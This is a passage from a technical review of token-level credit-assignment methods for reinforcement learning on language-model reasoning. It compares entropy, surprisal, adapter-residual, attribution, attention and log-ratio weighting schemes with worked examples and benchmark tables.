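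Measurements fill part of this gap. On Qwen3-8B-Base, Zhao and colleagues ranked the tokens of each response by entropy and sampled continuations to estimate κ. κ was roughly constant across the ranks, except in the top 0.25 percent, where it peaked at about six times that level. C fell exponentially down the ranking, halving with every 11 percent of the tokens in correct responses and every 15.5 percent in wrong ones. Low-entropy tokens therefore do carry little credit on average in this model. C followed the same pattern in seven other models.

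However, uniform credit already discounts near-certain tokens. He, Wu and colleagues point out that the gradient on the chosen token's logit, its score before conversion to a probability, is A(1 − p), where A is the advantage and p is the token's probability. At p = 0.999 the update is tiny, so masking the token removes little signal and little noise. Entropy weights enlarge the updates on the noisiest harmless tokens, such as the opening word, where the policy has many options.

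### A ceiling is not an estimate

The bounds limit how much a token can matter, but most uncertain tokens may matter far less than the bounds allow. The table applies the scores to the shirt problem, treating all the other tokens as certain. The forking-value weights are the weights each position would get if its importance were known exactly.

| Token | Entropy | Surprisal | Entropy weight | Surprisal weight | Forking-value weight | True advantage |
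|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening word | 2.0 | 2.30 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct discount step | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.31 | +0.20 |
| Connective | 1.4 | 1.20 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |
| "40" instead of "30" | 0.50 | 1.61 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.40 | −0.70 |
| Wrong total, "34" | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.29 | −0.10 |

Entropy weights assign 70 percent of the blame to the two harmless wording choices and only 10 percent to the error. The correct discount step gets 13 percent, or −0.08 of the −0.60, which is more than the error gets. Surprisal weights do better here because the error, "40", was an unlikely choice. They assign it 29 percent of the blame, but they still assign 63 percent to the wording choices.

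Surprisal helps only because the mistake was improbable. In the recovered error, the policy corrects itself with a token of probability 0.1, and the response earns +0.40. Surprisal weights give the correction 30 percent of the reward and the mistake 21 percent. Entropy weights give the correction 7 percent and the mistake 10 percent.

Even exact forking values would give the correct discount step a penalty of −0.18, larger than the penalty from either low-compute score, because a forking value describes the choice at a position, not the token that the policy picked there. The policy gets the discount wrong in 65 percent of all failed responses to this problem, so penalising that position is justified on average. This response is among the other 35 percent, and only a signal that distinguishes good choices from bad ones could identify it.

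*Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping* tested how well entropy identifies tokens that affect whether the answer is correct, using 500 responses from Qwen2.5-7B. It replaced each token with the policy's second most probable token, completed the response with greedy decoding, and checked whether the answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. At every cutoff, a ranking by entropy found fewer of these answer-changing tokens than two rankings based on the answer's sensitivity to each token. The test is noisy because it uses only one deterministic continuation per token.

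Entropy is therefore more useful for excluding tokens than for ranking those that remain, but which tokens are excluded depends on how the cutoff is set. Wang and colleagues' threshold of 0.672 would keep the opening word and the connective and discard all three tokens that affect the answer. If the response has 100 tokens, a filter that keeps the 20 percent of its tokens with the highest entropy would keep all five.

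CreditFilter, the method of Zhao and colleagues, applies a gradual filter of this kind:

weight = max(2^(−q/λ), floor)

q is the token's entropy rank within its response, from near 0 for the most uncertain token to 1 for the least. The half-width λ is 0.10 for correct responses and 0.14 for wrong ones, and only correct responses have a minimum weight, which is 0.1. In a wrong 100-token response, the five choices would get weights between 0.78 and 0.95, while the token at the middle of the ranking would get 0.08. The method gives the five choices similar weights, which is appropriate because entropy reveals little about them.

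### How the weights bias the gradient

Some scores distort the expected gradient more than others. For an unnormalised weight w that depends only on the prefix, such as raw entropy, the weight is the same for every token the policy might choose. It can therefore be moved outside the average:

E[ w · (R − b) · ∇log π(yₜ) | prefix ] = w · E[ (R − b) · ∇log π(yₜ) | prefix ]

Here b is the baseline. The update at this position changes in size but not direction, so better tokens still gain probability relative to worse ones. But all positions share the model's parameters, so enlarging some updates and shrinking others changes how much each position influences the total update, which no longer follows the gradient of expected reward.

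Surprisal depends on the chosen token, so it also changes the direction. Write V for the value of the prefix and A(yₜ) for the token's exact advantage. On average, R − b equals A(yₜ) + (V − b), so the expected update is

E[ −log π(yₜ) · A(yₜ) · ∇log π(yₜ) | prefix ] + (V − b) · E[ −log π(yₜ) · ∇log π(yₜ) | prefix ]

The last average is the gradient of the entropy, ∇Hₜ. Surprisal weights therefore add a term (V − b) · ∇Hₜ, even where no token affects the reward. Just before the connective in the shirt problem, the value V is 0.80 and the baseline b is 0.60. The difference of 0.20 pushes the policy to choose its connectives more randomly, although the choice doesn't affect the reward. After a mistake, V is below the baseline, and the same term pushes the policy to be more certain.

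Normalising within a response causes a similar problem for entropy weights, because the total includes the entropy of later tokens. Suppose the entropy at a connective's position is 1.4, and one choice of connective usually leads to a total entropy of 8 while another leads to a total of 4. Their weights are 1.4/8 = 0.18 and 1.4/4 = 0.35. If both leave the value at 0.80, both have an average surplus of 0.20, but the second is reinforced twice as strongly. CreditFilter's ranking also depends on later tokens. The proof that its weights target the right quantity assumes that later tokens carry no further information about the current token's credit once the prefix and outcome are known.

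Without a cap, an entropy bonus does not change the expected gradient, because α · Hₜ does not depend on the chosen token and so acts as a baseline. A capped bonus does change it, because the cap depends on |A|, which depends on the reward. Even without a cap, the bonus changes individual updates. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping* notes that the total bonus grows with the length of the response and the number of uncertain tokens, so two responses with the same advantage can produce updates of systematically different sizes.

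Tan and colleagues prove that GTPO's shaped rewards for correct responses keep the same total at each position, provided α₁ + α₂ = 1. The gradient still changes, because each reward multiplies a different token's score. They show that this difference disappears if correct responses eventually have equal entropies at every position, but that is an assumption about training that the method does not ensure.

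### Training only on uncertain tokens

Wang and colleagues compared their mask with ordinary DAPO on three base models, using the same settings and six mathematics benchmarks. Average accuracy rose from 66.6 to 70.7 percent for Qwen3-32B, from 61.4 to 64.4 for Qwen3-14B and from 53.7 to 54.2 for Qwen3-8B. The largest gain was 11 points, for the 32B model on AIME 2025. Training the 8B model only on the other 80 percent of tokens did much worse than training it on all tokens.

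Masking also lengthened answers by 24 percent for the 32B model and 61 percent for the 14B model. Wang and colleagues attribute the performance gains to exploration, since the mask kept the policy's overall entropy higher. Longer reasoning may account for part of the improvement, and the comparison does not separate its effect from that of better credit assignment. The mask also helped Llama-3.1-8B, but the model scored so low with or without it that Wang and colleagues call the result less convincing.

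He, Wu and colleagues divided the tokens further, by entropy and by whether the response was correct, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one of the four groups at a time. "High" entropy meant above the group's average. In correct responses, training on low-entropy tokens took 5.5 times as many steps to reach the same AIME 2024 accuracy as training on high-entropy ones, and made the policy's answers much less varied. In wrong responses, training on high-entropy tokens converged about 1.5 times faster than training on low-entropy ones and reached higher accuracy. Training on any of the four groups produced some improvement.

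Other researchers have since run the mask as a baseline. *Entropy Is Not Enough* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also tests it on questions about images. The table gives average accuracy on each study's own benchmarks. Ordinary training is DAPO except in the last row, where it is GRPO.

| Study | Model | All tokens | Top 20 percent | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | 66.6 | 70.7 | +4.1 |
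| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | 61.4 | 64.4 | +3.0 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 53.7 | 54.2 | +0.5 |
| Tan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B | 46.7 | 47.7 | +1.0 |
| Tan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 37.8 | 41.7 | +3.9 |
| He, Wu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 47.2 | 47.9 | +0.7 |
| He, Wu and colleagues | DeepScaleR-1.5B | 55.1 | 53.7 | −1.4 |
| Jin and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, images | 57.1 | 56.5 | −0.6 |

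The mask usually helps on mathematics, but by less than the original 32B result suggests. The 3.9-point gain for Qwen2.5-7B is partly due to a weak baseline, since plain GRPO averaged 40.7. Tan and colleagues found a smaller gain on a 32B model than Wang and colleagues did, and they limited responses to 4,096 tokens rather than about 20,000. This would fit the idea that the mask works partly by encouraging longer reasoning, although the base models also differ.

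In Jin and colleagues' visual tests, entropy selection barely beat random selection. They measured image sensitivity by adding noise to each image and recording how much the next-token probabilities changed. The top 20 percent of tokens by entropy missed 41 percent of the most image-sensitive tokens. A clear image can make the policy confident, and so lower its entropy, at tokens that state what the image shows. This is consistent with the 1 − p bound. A confident reading has little advantage over the policy's rare alternatives, but training on it can still improve how the model reads other images. Combining entropy with image sensitivity raised the average to 58.8.

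Uncertain tokens also tend to occur close together. *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026) used entropy to choose where to branch a response and found that the four highest-entropy tokens often fell in one small region. Forcing them apart by 10 percent of the response's length raised the pass rate from 12.0 to 15.3, and averaging entropy over sentences raised it to 17.3. The same clustering could make token weights count one point of uncertainty several times.

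### Do the gains come from finding the right tokens?

A method can improve accuracy without locating the tokens that matter, so control experiments are more informative than headline gains. On AIME 2024, Jin and colleagues found that using the top 10 or 20 percent of tokens by entropy worked much better than using the same number of random tokens. Entropy therefore contains useful information for mathematics. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping* replaced the entropy bonus with random weights between 0 and 1. Across three models, random weights scored 0 to 0.5 points below plain GRPO, while the entropy bonus scored 0.6 to 1.2 points above it. This is a weaker control than shuffling the entropy scores among the tokens, because random weights do not have the same spread as entropy.

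Tan and colleagues also tested GRPO-S, which applies the same entropy idea to whole responses. It scales each response's reward by the response's average entropy and gives every token in that response equal credit. GRPO-S beat GTPO in four of six comparisons of average accuracy. On AIME 2024 with Qwen2.5-7B, for example, GRPO-S scored 34.7 percent, GTPO 34.2 and GRPO 28.4. Most of GTPO's gain may therefore not depend on distinguishing tokens within a response.

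It is also unclear why HAPO works. It averaged 48.6 percent with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with 47.2 for DAPO and 43.8 for GRPO, although it changes credit by at most 10 percent. Returning high-entropy tokens to ordinary credit lowered the score by 1.2 points when done in correct responses and 1.4 when done in wrong ones. Doing the same for low-entropy tokens lowered it by 0.5 and 0.9. The high-entropy adjustments helped more, but they don't explain the whole gain.

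Divergence weights are the clearest case in which a gain in accuracy is not evidence that a weighting found the important tokens. In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) weighted each token by how far the policy had moved from its previous update, rather than from the original model. Over three runs, giving more weight to tokens that had changed a lot raised average accuracy from 42.5 to 45.1 percent. The opposite weighting, which favored tokens that had changed little, raised it nearly as much, to 44.9 percent.

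The same study mainly compared Qwen2.5-32B before and after reinforcement learning. Next-token probabilities were almost unchanged at more than 98 percent of positions after GRPO training and at more than 83 percent after DAPO. The researchers then let the original model write solutions but took tokens from the GRPO-trained model wherever the two clearly disagreed. Changing about 38 tokens per response, or 4 percent, raised AIME 2024 accuracy from 8 percent to 25 percent, matching the trained model. When the trained model wrote the solutions instead, substituting about 29 tokens from the original model erased the gain.

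In these results, a few tokens account for most of what training changes, but both models learned these sparse changes from uniform credit, so the results do not show that training needs token weights. The changed tokens also do not always have high entropy in the original model. GRPO changed mainly high-entropy predictions, but DAPO also changed many low-entropy ones. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' report, found changes almost only at high-entropy tokens in Qwen3-14B, but its sample contained just 2,048 tokens.

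Surprisal has less support than entropy as a training signal. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) compared the two in its own credit rule when training Qwen3-4B-Base and found surprisal less suitable. It suggests this is because surprisal doesn't distinguish a rare pick at a confident position from a real decision. The entropy term derived above is another possible cause. *Which Tokens Matter?* (2026) warns that emphasising improbable tokens can make gradients noisier, and proposes judging surprisal relative to entropy. In the shirt problem, dividing surprisal by entropy would give the "40" 52 percent of the weight and the two wording choices 33 percent between them, but a harmless, unusual word at a confident position would stand out just as clearly.

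CreditFilter reports the largest recent gains for an entropy-based method. Averaged over three seeds on Qwen3-8B-Base, it beat DAPO by 7.7 points on MATH500, 10.5 on AIME 2024 and 9.1 on AIME 2025. On the first seed, it also beat the 80/20 mask by 4 to 5 points. Zhao and colleagues found that both the ranking within each response and the measured width of the filter contributed to the gains. But the method also reduces the updates from correct responses on easy prompts, and removing that feature lowered scores by 3 to 8 points. CreditFilter trained on 2.1 times as many tokens as DAPO in the same number of steps, though it kept its lead when the token counts were equal. It also moved the policy up to 2.3 times as far from its starting point as uniform credit did, so comparing the two at equal policy change would better estimate what the entropy ranking contributes.

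## Weights from adapter activations and attribution to the answer

Output probabilities are a poor guide to which uncertain tokens affect the answer, so some researchers have computed token weights from the model's internals. One method measures how much fine-tuning has changed the model's activations at each token. Other methods estimate how strongly a token influences the final answer or a reward model's score, or how much later tokens attend to it.

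### Low-rank adapters

Most of a language model's parameters are entries in large matrices, and full fine-tuning can change all of them. Low-rank adaptation, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced, freezes each chosen matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices, A and B, beside it. For an input x, the layer then computes

h = W₀x + (α/r) · BAx

The rank r is the number of rows in A and columns in B, and α is a fixed scaling constant. If W₀ has 2,048 rows and columns, it contains about 4.2 million entries, while an adapter of rank 64 contains about 262,000. On the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, LoRA cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000 and GPU memory by a factor of three.

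Training normally starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, as *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* describes. The product BA is then zero, so a new adapter changes nothing until the first update.

### Weighting tokens by the adapter's effect

Lafuente-Mercado proposes Adapter-Residual Credit Assignment (ARCA), which gives more credit to tokens where the adapter changes the model's activations more. It takes four steps:

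1. Run the prompt and response through the model with the adapter on, and record the last layer's hidden state at each position. This is the vector from which the model calculates its next-token probabilities.
2. Switch the adapter off and run the same text again.
3. Subtract one hidden state from the other at each position, and take the length of the difference, called the residual, as the token's score.
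4. Convert the scores into token weights with the same formula as for surprisal and entropy, including its small constant ε.

The second run needs no gradients. Divergence weights require the same run, because the model without its adapter is the reference model.

As an invented example, suppose the residuals at the five choices in the shirt problem have lengths of 2, 3, 1, 3 and 1, and the residuals elsewhere are negligible. The weights are then 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, so the correct discount step and the "40" each receive −0.18 of the −0.60. ARCA cannot give them different signs, because a length is never negative. It also cannot distinguish "40" from "30" at the same position, because the hidden state that predicts a token depends only on the prefix.

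### The argument against output-based weights

Lafuente-Mercado uses three propositions to argue that surprisal, entropy reduction and divergence from the reference model become poor signals under LoRA. The adapter can change a token's log-probability by at most 2Lβ, where β is the length of the longest residual in the response and L is the largest factor by which the model's output matrix can stretch a vector.

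The first proposition is that surprisal weights stay close to those of the base model when the adapter's effect is small. The same holds for entropy-reduction weights. The published bound on the total difference between the two sets of weights is 4Lβ divided by the sum of the base model's surprisals. But the proof limits the change at each token separately, and these changes can add up over the response, so the divisor should be the average surprisal. For 300 tokens with an average surprisal of 0.3 and log-probability changes of up to 0.1, the published bound is 0.002 and the corrected one is 0.67, where the largest possible difference is 2. The proposition still holds for a small enough adapter, but with a far weaker guarantee.

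The second proposition concerns divergence weights. Every divergence score lies between 0 and 2Lβ, so all the scores shrink with the adapter's effect. If ε is larger than the scores, the weights become uniform. If ε is negligible, tiny differences between the scores determine the weights, which may concentrate on a few arbitrary tokens.

The third proposition is that ARCA's scores still vary across positions. Each layer's adapter receives different activations at different positions, and Lafuente-Mercado argues that this variation carries through to the residual. But the layers' contributions can offset each other. Suppose one layer contributes vectors of length 1 and 3 at two positions, and another contributes vectors of length 2 and 0, with all nonzero vectors pointing in the same direction. Both layers' contributions vary, but the residual has length 3 at both positions. The claimed lower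 bound on the variation therefore does not hold in general, although exact offsetting across a whole response seems unlikely.

A larger problem is that the first two propositions assume that the adapter has a small effect, which low rank does not guarantee. Rank limits the directions in which a matrix can change, but not how much it changes. *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning* (Rottman, Tonin and colleagues, 2026) did find that policies with lower-rank adapters stayed closer to the reference model in short training runs on models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. *Structure Over Scale* found that raising the rank beyond a threshold could cause the policy to fail irrecoverably. Full fine-tuning that changes a model only slightly would satisfy the same assumptions as LoRA.

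The second proposition also applies to ARCA. Halving a small adapter's effect roughly halves both the divergence scores and the residuals. Either ε dominates both or small differences determine both. At the start, B is zero and ARCA's weights are uniform. Its first non-uniform weights depend on where the first, uniformly weighted update happened to change the activations.

Surprisal weights may also assign credit well even though they resemble the base model's. Credit should follow a token's effect on the reward, and the base model's uncertain choices may be the ones that affect it most. Lafuente-Mercado also suggests that degraded token weights explain why Lee and Tong (2025) found GRPO with LoRA unstable when training on all tokens. But ordinary GRPO weights all tokens equally, so a failure of surprisal or divergence weights cannot explain its instability.

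### Measuring how concentrated the weights are

Two statistics describe how unevenly a method spreads its weights over T tokens. For weights that sum to 1, they are

Gini coefficient: G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |wᵢ − wⱼ| / (2T)

Effective-token ratio: 1 / (T · Σₜ wₜ²)

Uniform weights have a Gini coefficient of 0 and an effective-token ratio of 1. If k of the T tokens share all the weight equally, the Gini coefficient is 1 − k/T and the ratio is k/T. A ratio of 0.05 therefore means the weights are about as concentrated as if 5 percent of the tokens shared all the weight equally.

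### The seven-run experiment

Lafuente-Mercado trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on MATH with GRPO and LoRA, using four responses per prompt, each up to 512 tokens long. All seven runs lasted 100 steps and used the same random seed, and the test set had 200 problems. Greedy accuracy is the score when the model always picks its most probable token, and pass@4 is the share of problems for which at least one of four sampled answers is correct.

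| Weights | Rank | Greedy accuracy | Pass@4 | Average training reward | Gini | Effective-token ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 64 | 0.620 | 0.675 | 0.362 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| Surprisal | 64 | 0.520 | 0.650 | 0.326 | 0.941 | 0.052 |
| Entropy reduction | 64 | 0.600 | 0.700 | 0.367 | 0.920 | 0.073 |
| Divergence | 64 | 0.565 | 0.670 | 0.351 | 0.939 | 0.055 |
| ARCA | 4 | 0.525 | 0.640 | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.467 |
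| ARCA | 16 | 0.510 | 0.655 | 0.336 | 0.388 | 0.460 |
| ARCA | 64 | 0.590 | 0.680 | 0.353 | 0.490 | 0.334 |

Uniform weights had the highest greedy accuracy, and entropy-reduction weights had the highest pass@4. ARCA at rank 64 scored three points (six problems) below uniform weights on greedy accuracy. The standard error of a difference between two independent scores near 0.6 on 200 problems is about five points, so the test is too small to rank the two. The ten-point gap between uniform and surprisal weights is about two standard errors, but it is one of many possible comparisons, and a different training seed might change it. Lafuente-Mercado presents the accuracy figures as descriptive and bases the argument for ARCA on the concentration statistics.

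The runs at ranks 4 and 16 have no uniform baseline at the same rank, so their lower accuracy may come from the smaller adapters, ARCA's weights or chance. The rank-4 adapter had 4.36 million trainable parameters, one-sixteenth as many as the rank-64 adapter.

The concentration results are much clearer. The three output-based methods concentrate credit about as much as if 5 to 7 percent of the tokens shared it equally, compared with 33 percent for ARCA at the same rank. Lafuente-Mercado calls the output-based weights "spuriously sparse" and attributes this to LoRA. But the experiment has no run with full fine-tuning, so it cannot show that LoRA caused the sparsity. Models without adapters also have sparse scores. About half the tokens Wang and colleagues examined had an entropy below 0.01. *Sparse but Critical* likewise found little divergence from the base model at most positions, in models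 that it does not describe as LoRA-trained. Average divergence was highest near the start of a response and rose slightly again near the end. Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model changed many more positions, so the training objective can also affect sparsity.

Sparse weights can also be correct. If the shirt response has 100 tokens and only five involve a real choice, weights proportional to the true forking values have an effective-token ratio of 0.03, and weights proportional to the absolute advantages have a ratio of 0.02. Both are sparser than any weights in the experiment, and ARCA's broader weights would have to give substantial credit to tokens with no effect. A token can have a large residual even when it is nearly certain. If its logit leads the only alternative by 10 with the adapter off and by 9 with it on, the hidden state has changed noticeably, but the token's probability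 stays above 0.9998 and the absolute value of its advantage is at most 0.0002.

ARCA may also reinforce its own pattern, because it gives larger updates to positions where the adapter already acts. Those updates may increase the adapter's effect there, even if the first changes were accidental. Lafuente-Mercado interprets a large residual as a sign that an update at that position can have a large effect, but even this would not show that the position affects the reward. Shuffling ARCA's weights within each response, as in the checking procedure above, would help test whether the placement of the weights is informative.

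### Which tokens change the answer

*Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping* measures each token's influence on the model's final answer. Its masking version replaces one token with a padding token, leaves the rest of the response unchanged, and runs the model again. The token's score is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original answer probabilities to the new ones, which measures how much the two distributions differ. Scoring every token in a response of T tokens takes T extra forward passes.

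A low score guarantees that masking the token has little effect on the probability of a correct answer. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL divergence of I limits the change to at most √(I/2), so a score of 0.02 limits it to 0.10. A high score does not guarantee any effect on that probability, because masking may only move probability from one wrong answer to another.

The guarantee also holds only if the other tokens stay fixed. If the method masks the "40" in the shirt problem, the text still gives a tax of 4 and a total of 34, so the model will probably still answer 34. The "40" may then receive a low score, although it reduces the chance of success by 0.70. The "34" would probably receive a high score, although its advantage is only −0.10. Sampling continuations avoids this problem because the policy rewrites everything after the token. Even so, the masking version found more answer-changing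 tokens than entropy in the earlier token-replacement test.

Keeping the text fixed helps with the recovered error. Once the response contains the correction, masking the original "40" should barely change the answer, so the mistake receives little of the reward. In the habitual error, masking could show that the "40" influences the wrong answer, but the advantage to be weighted is still zero.

The gradient version takes less compute. It adds small random noise to all the token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input) and calculates the KL divergence between the original and noisy answer probabilities. One backward pass gives the gradient with respect to every embedding. Each token's score is the absolute value of the dot product of its embedding and the corresponding gradient. The noise is necessary because the divergence is at its minimum when the inputs match,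 so its gradient there is zero. But the noise also makes the scores depend on the particular sample drawn.

Both versions rescale the scores to between 0 and 1 within a response. They reduce the weights of tokens below a threshold τ and increase those above it:

below τ: weight = score / τ

above τ: weight = 1 + 2 · (score − τ) / (1 − τ)

With τ = 0.4, the value used in the main experiments, a score of 0.2 gives a weight of 0.5 and a score of 0.7 gives a weight of 2. The method then rescales the weights to average 1, which keeps the total advantage the same as in GRPO. The table shows average scores on mathematics benchmarks. The two 7B averages include both single-attempt accuracy and success within 32 attempts.

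| Model | GRPO | Entropy bonus | Gradient version | Masking version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.3 | 52.5 | 53.2 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 57.3 | 57.9 | 59.2 | 59.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 47.8 | 48.9 | 49.2 | 49.7 |

The masking version beat the entropy bonus by 0.8 to 1.6 points. Its update phase took 4.2 times as long per token as GRPO's with the masked copies processed in parallel, and 18.7 times as long with them processed one by one. The gradient version took 1.4 times as long and kept most of the gain. These ratios exclude response generation, so the slowdown over a whole training run would be smaller.

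The results depend heavily on how the method turns scores into weights. With the gradient version on Qwen2.5-7B, a threshold of 0.3 gave 78.1 percent on MATH500, compared with 75.8 for GRPO, while a threshold of 0.7 gave 74.2. Reducing some weights without increasing any gave 70.1, and increasing some without reducing any gave 61.3 in an unstable run. A plausible importance score can therefore produce worse results than uniform credit.

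The definition of "the answer" matters less. Averaging the model's raw output scores across the answer gave 78.4 percent on MATH500, using only the last position gave 78.0, and using the likelihood of the written answer gave 77.3.

### Gradients of a reward model

A process reward model gives one score to a whole step, which may contain hundreds of tokens. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, divide that score among the step's tokens. They define a token's influence as the change in the reward model's score when a neutral "null" token takes its place. Calculating this exactly takes one forward pass per token, so they approximate it:

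influence of token t ≈ ∇R · (eₜ − e_null)

Here eₜ is the token's embedding, e_null is the null token's embedding, and ∇R is the gradient of the score with respect to eₜ. One forward and one backward pass give all the influences in a step. The method needs no new training, but its signal is still learned.

The approximation assumes that the score changes linearly between the two embeddings, which can fail badly when the reward model is confident. Suppose the score is σ(10x − 5), where σ is the logistic function, x = 0 is the null token and x = 1 is the actual token. Replacing the actual token with the null token lowers the score from 0.993 to 0.007, a change of 0.99. The curve is almost flat at x = 1, so the approximation gives only 0.07.

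Even an exact calculation would miss redundancy. If either of two sentences is enough for the reward model to give a high score, replacing a token in one of them may not change the score.

In the October 2026 version of the method, each token receives

token reward = R + η · R · |influence| / (sum of |influence| over the step)

with η = 0.5, and the algorithm adds this to the usual GRPO advantage. The adjustment is small. In a 50-token step, an average token receives 1.01 times R, and a token with 20 percent of the total influence receives 1.10 times R.

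The reported gains are nonetheless large. Across five sets of results on text-only models, average gains over GRPO ranged from 2.5 to 9.4 points. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 48.0 percent with GRPO, 50.6 when every token also received its step's score, and 53.8 with the token-level adjustment. The comparison with step scores matters most because it separates the effect of finer credit from that of the extra information in the reward model.

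Several details make the 3.2-point gain from finer credit less certain. Using the end-of-turn token instead of the padding token as the null token lowered the average from 53.8 to 50.3, below the result with no token-level adjustment. Changing the reward model lowered the average to as little as 50.0. Published versions of the method also differ. The earlier version, in the proceedings of the computer vision conference CVPR, weights tokens by the exponential of their signed influence, so in a step with a negative score it gives the largest penalty to the token that raised the score most.

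The October version corrects this by using absolute influence, but the benchmark scores of the four text-only models are the same in both versions wherever the reported results overlap. Both versions also report the same pair of averages, 52.6 and 53.8, but the CVPR version uses them to compare the simple approximation with one that averages gradients at several points, while the October version uses them to compare signed with absolute influence. The published numbers therefore do not establish which formula produced the gains.

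*Grad2Reward* (2026) applies a similar calculation to open-ended tasks that have no automatic checker. A language model judges the response, and the method attributes the log-probability of that verdict to the response's tokens.

Hu and colleagues instead convert reward-model gradients into a preferred direction of change in the policy's logits, then compare it with the direction in which GRPO would push the logits. The method gives more weight to tokens where the two directions agree. In the shirt problem, GRPO would make both the "40" and the correct discount step less likely. With an accurate reward model, the preferred direction would match the first change and oppose the second, so the method could reduce the penalty on the discount step but not turn it into a reward.

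### Attention from later tokens

At each position, a transformer's attention heads assign weights to the current and earlier positions and combine information from them in proportion to those weights. *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses these weights to choose tokens for extra credit. It separates the heads that attend furthest back from those that attend mainly to recent text. A token's *future attention influence* is the average attention it receives, in the heads that attend furthest back, from tokens 10 to 100 positions later.

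A second score marks the starts of phrases, where the short-range heads briefly attend further back. The method multiplies the advantages of the selected tokens by 1.5, whether positive or negative. A combined rule selects the 40 percent of tokens with the most future attention influence. If the preceding words largely determine a token, the rule transfers part of that token's bonus to the start of its phrase.

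The scores require one extra forward pass through a copy of the policy, because the fast attention software used in training does not keep the full attention weights. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. Context length is the maximum, in tokens.

| Model and context length | GRPO | Random tokens | High-entropy tokens | Combined attention rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base, 1,024 | 37.1 | 37.1 | 37.2 | 39.2 |
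| Qwen3-8B-Base, 1,024 | 39.4 | 39.6 | 40.1 | 43.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, 8,192 | 44.8 | 44.7 | 44.5 | 47.3 |

Giving the same bonus to random tokens hardly helped, so a larger update alone does not explain the gain. On the 8B model, giving the bonus to the 40 percent of tokens with the least future attention influence lowered the average to 33.1. Attention therefore seems to contain useful information about which tokens to train on, and the evidence for using it is stronger than the evidence for ARCA.

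It is less clear whether the method finds the tokens that determine success. Li, Dong and colleagues replaced tokens in 70 problems and let the model continue. In 87 percent of trials, replacing tokens with high future attention influence changed the later wording more than replacing tokens with low influence. The average overlap in content words was 0.53 after high-influence replacements and 0.63 after low-influence ones. But this test measures changes in wording, and a different explanation can still reach the same answer.

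*How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026) follows attention through chains of tokens and gives more credit to the tokens that carry more of the flow towards the answer. *AnchorCredit* (2026) works with structured outputs whose parts receive separate rewards. It uses attention from each part back to the reasoning sentences to decide which reward each sentence should receive, but treats attention only as an estimate of association. If a sentence receives nearly equal attention from every part, the method has little basis for choosing among their rewards.

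## Log-probability ratios used as values or rewards

Weights from activations, attention or attribution divide a response's advantage among its tokens but cannot change its sign. A *log-ratio* is the log-probability one model gives a token minus the log-probability another model gives the same token at the same prefix, so it can be positive or negative. By itself, it measures only how the two models differ, which is all that divergence weights use. The methods below make it usable as a value or reward by training one of the models on outcomes or showing it the correct answer. They lie between intrinsic and learned signals because the score is computed from token probabilities but depends on information from outside the policy.

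### When a log-ratio equals an advantage

Kang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *VIMPO*, consider a policy that pays a penalty for drifting from a frozen reference model. At each prefix, the optimal policy π* maximises

average of Q*(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Q*(y) is the value after token y when π* writes the rest, β sets the strength of the penalty, and the KL divergence is the policy's average log-ratio to the reference model. The solution is

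π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(Q*(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms gives

β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) = Q*(y) − β log Z

Averaging both sides over π* gives β KL* = V* − β log Z, where V* is the value before the token. Subtracting this from the previous line leaves

β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) − β KL* = Q*(y) − V*

The right-hand side is the token's advantage. The KL term is the same for every token at a prefix, so it only sets the zero point.

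In the shirt problem, suppose the reference model gives "40" a probability of 0.2 and "30" a probability of 0.8, and the values after them stay at 0.10 and 0.975. With β = 0.5, the optimal policy gives "40" a probability of 0.042. The scaled log-ratio for "40" is −0.785, and subtracting the KL term of 0.054 gives −0.839, which is the advantage under the optimal policy. This is larger in magnitude than the −0.70 in the original example because the optimal policy succeeds more often from this prefix.

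The equation may not hold for a policy still in training. The log-ratio then measures only how much training has changed a token's probability so far, and that change may not have been an improvement. At the start of training, every log-ratio is 0, even though the "40" already has an advantage of −0.70.

### Implicit process rewards and PRIME

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, use the log-ratio as a trainable reward. Their reward model π_φ is itself a language model, and its score for a whole response is the sum of the token scores

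rₜ = β log(π_φ(yₜ | prefix) / π_ref(yₜ | prefix))

They train this sum to predict whether the answer is correct, then treat the individual terms as *implicit process rewards*, so no one has to label the steps. The model was better at selecting among sampled answers to MATH problems than a step grader trained on Monte Carlo labels. Collecting those labels took about 39 times as much compute as training an outcome model. Adding step labels to the implicit model's training did not improve it further.

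Yuan and colleagues justify the token scores with an identity. The sum of the scores up to token t is

β log E[ exp(r(y)/β) ]

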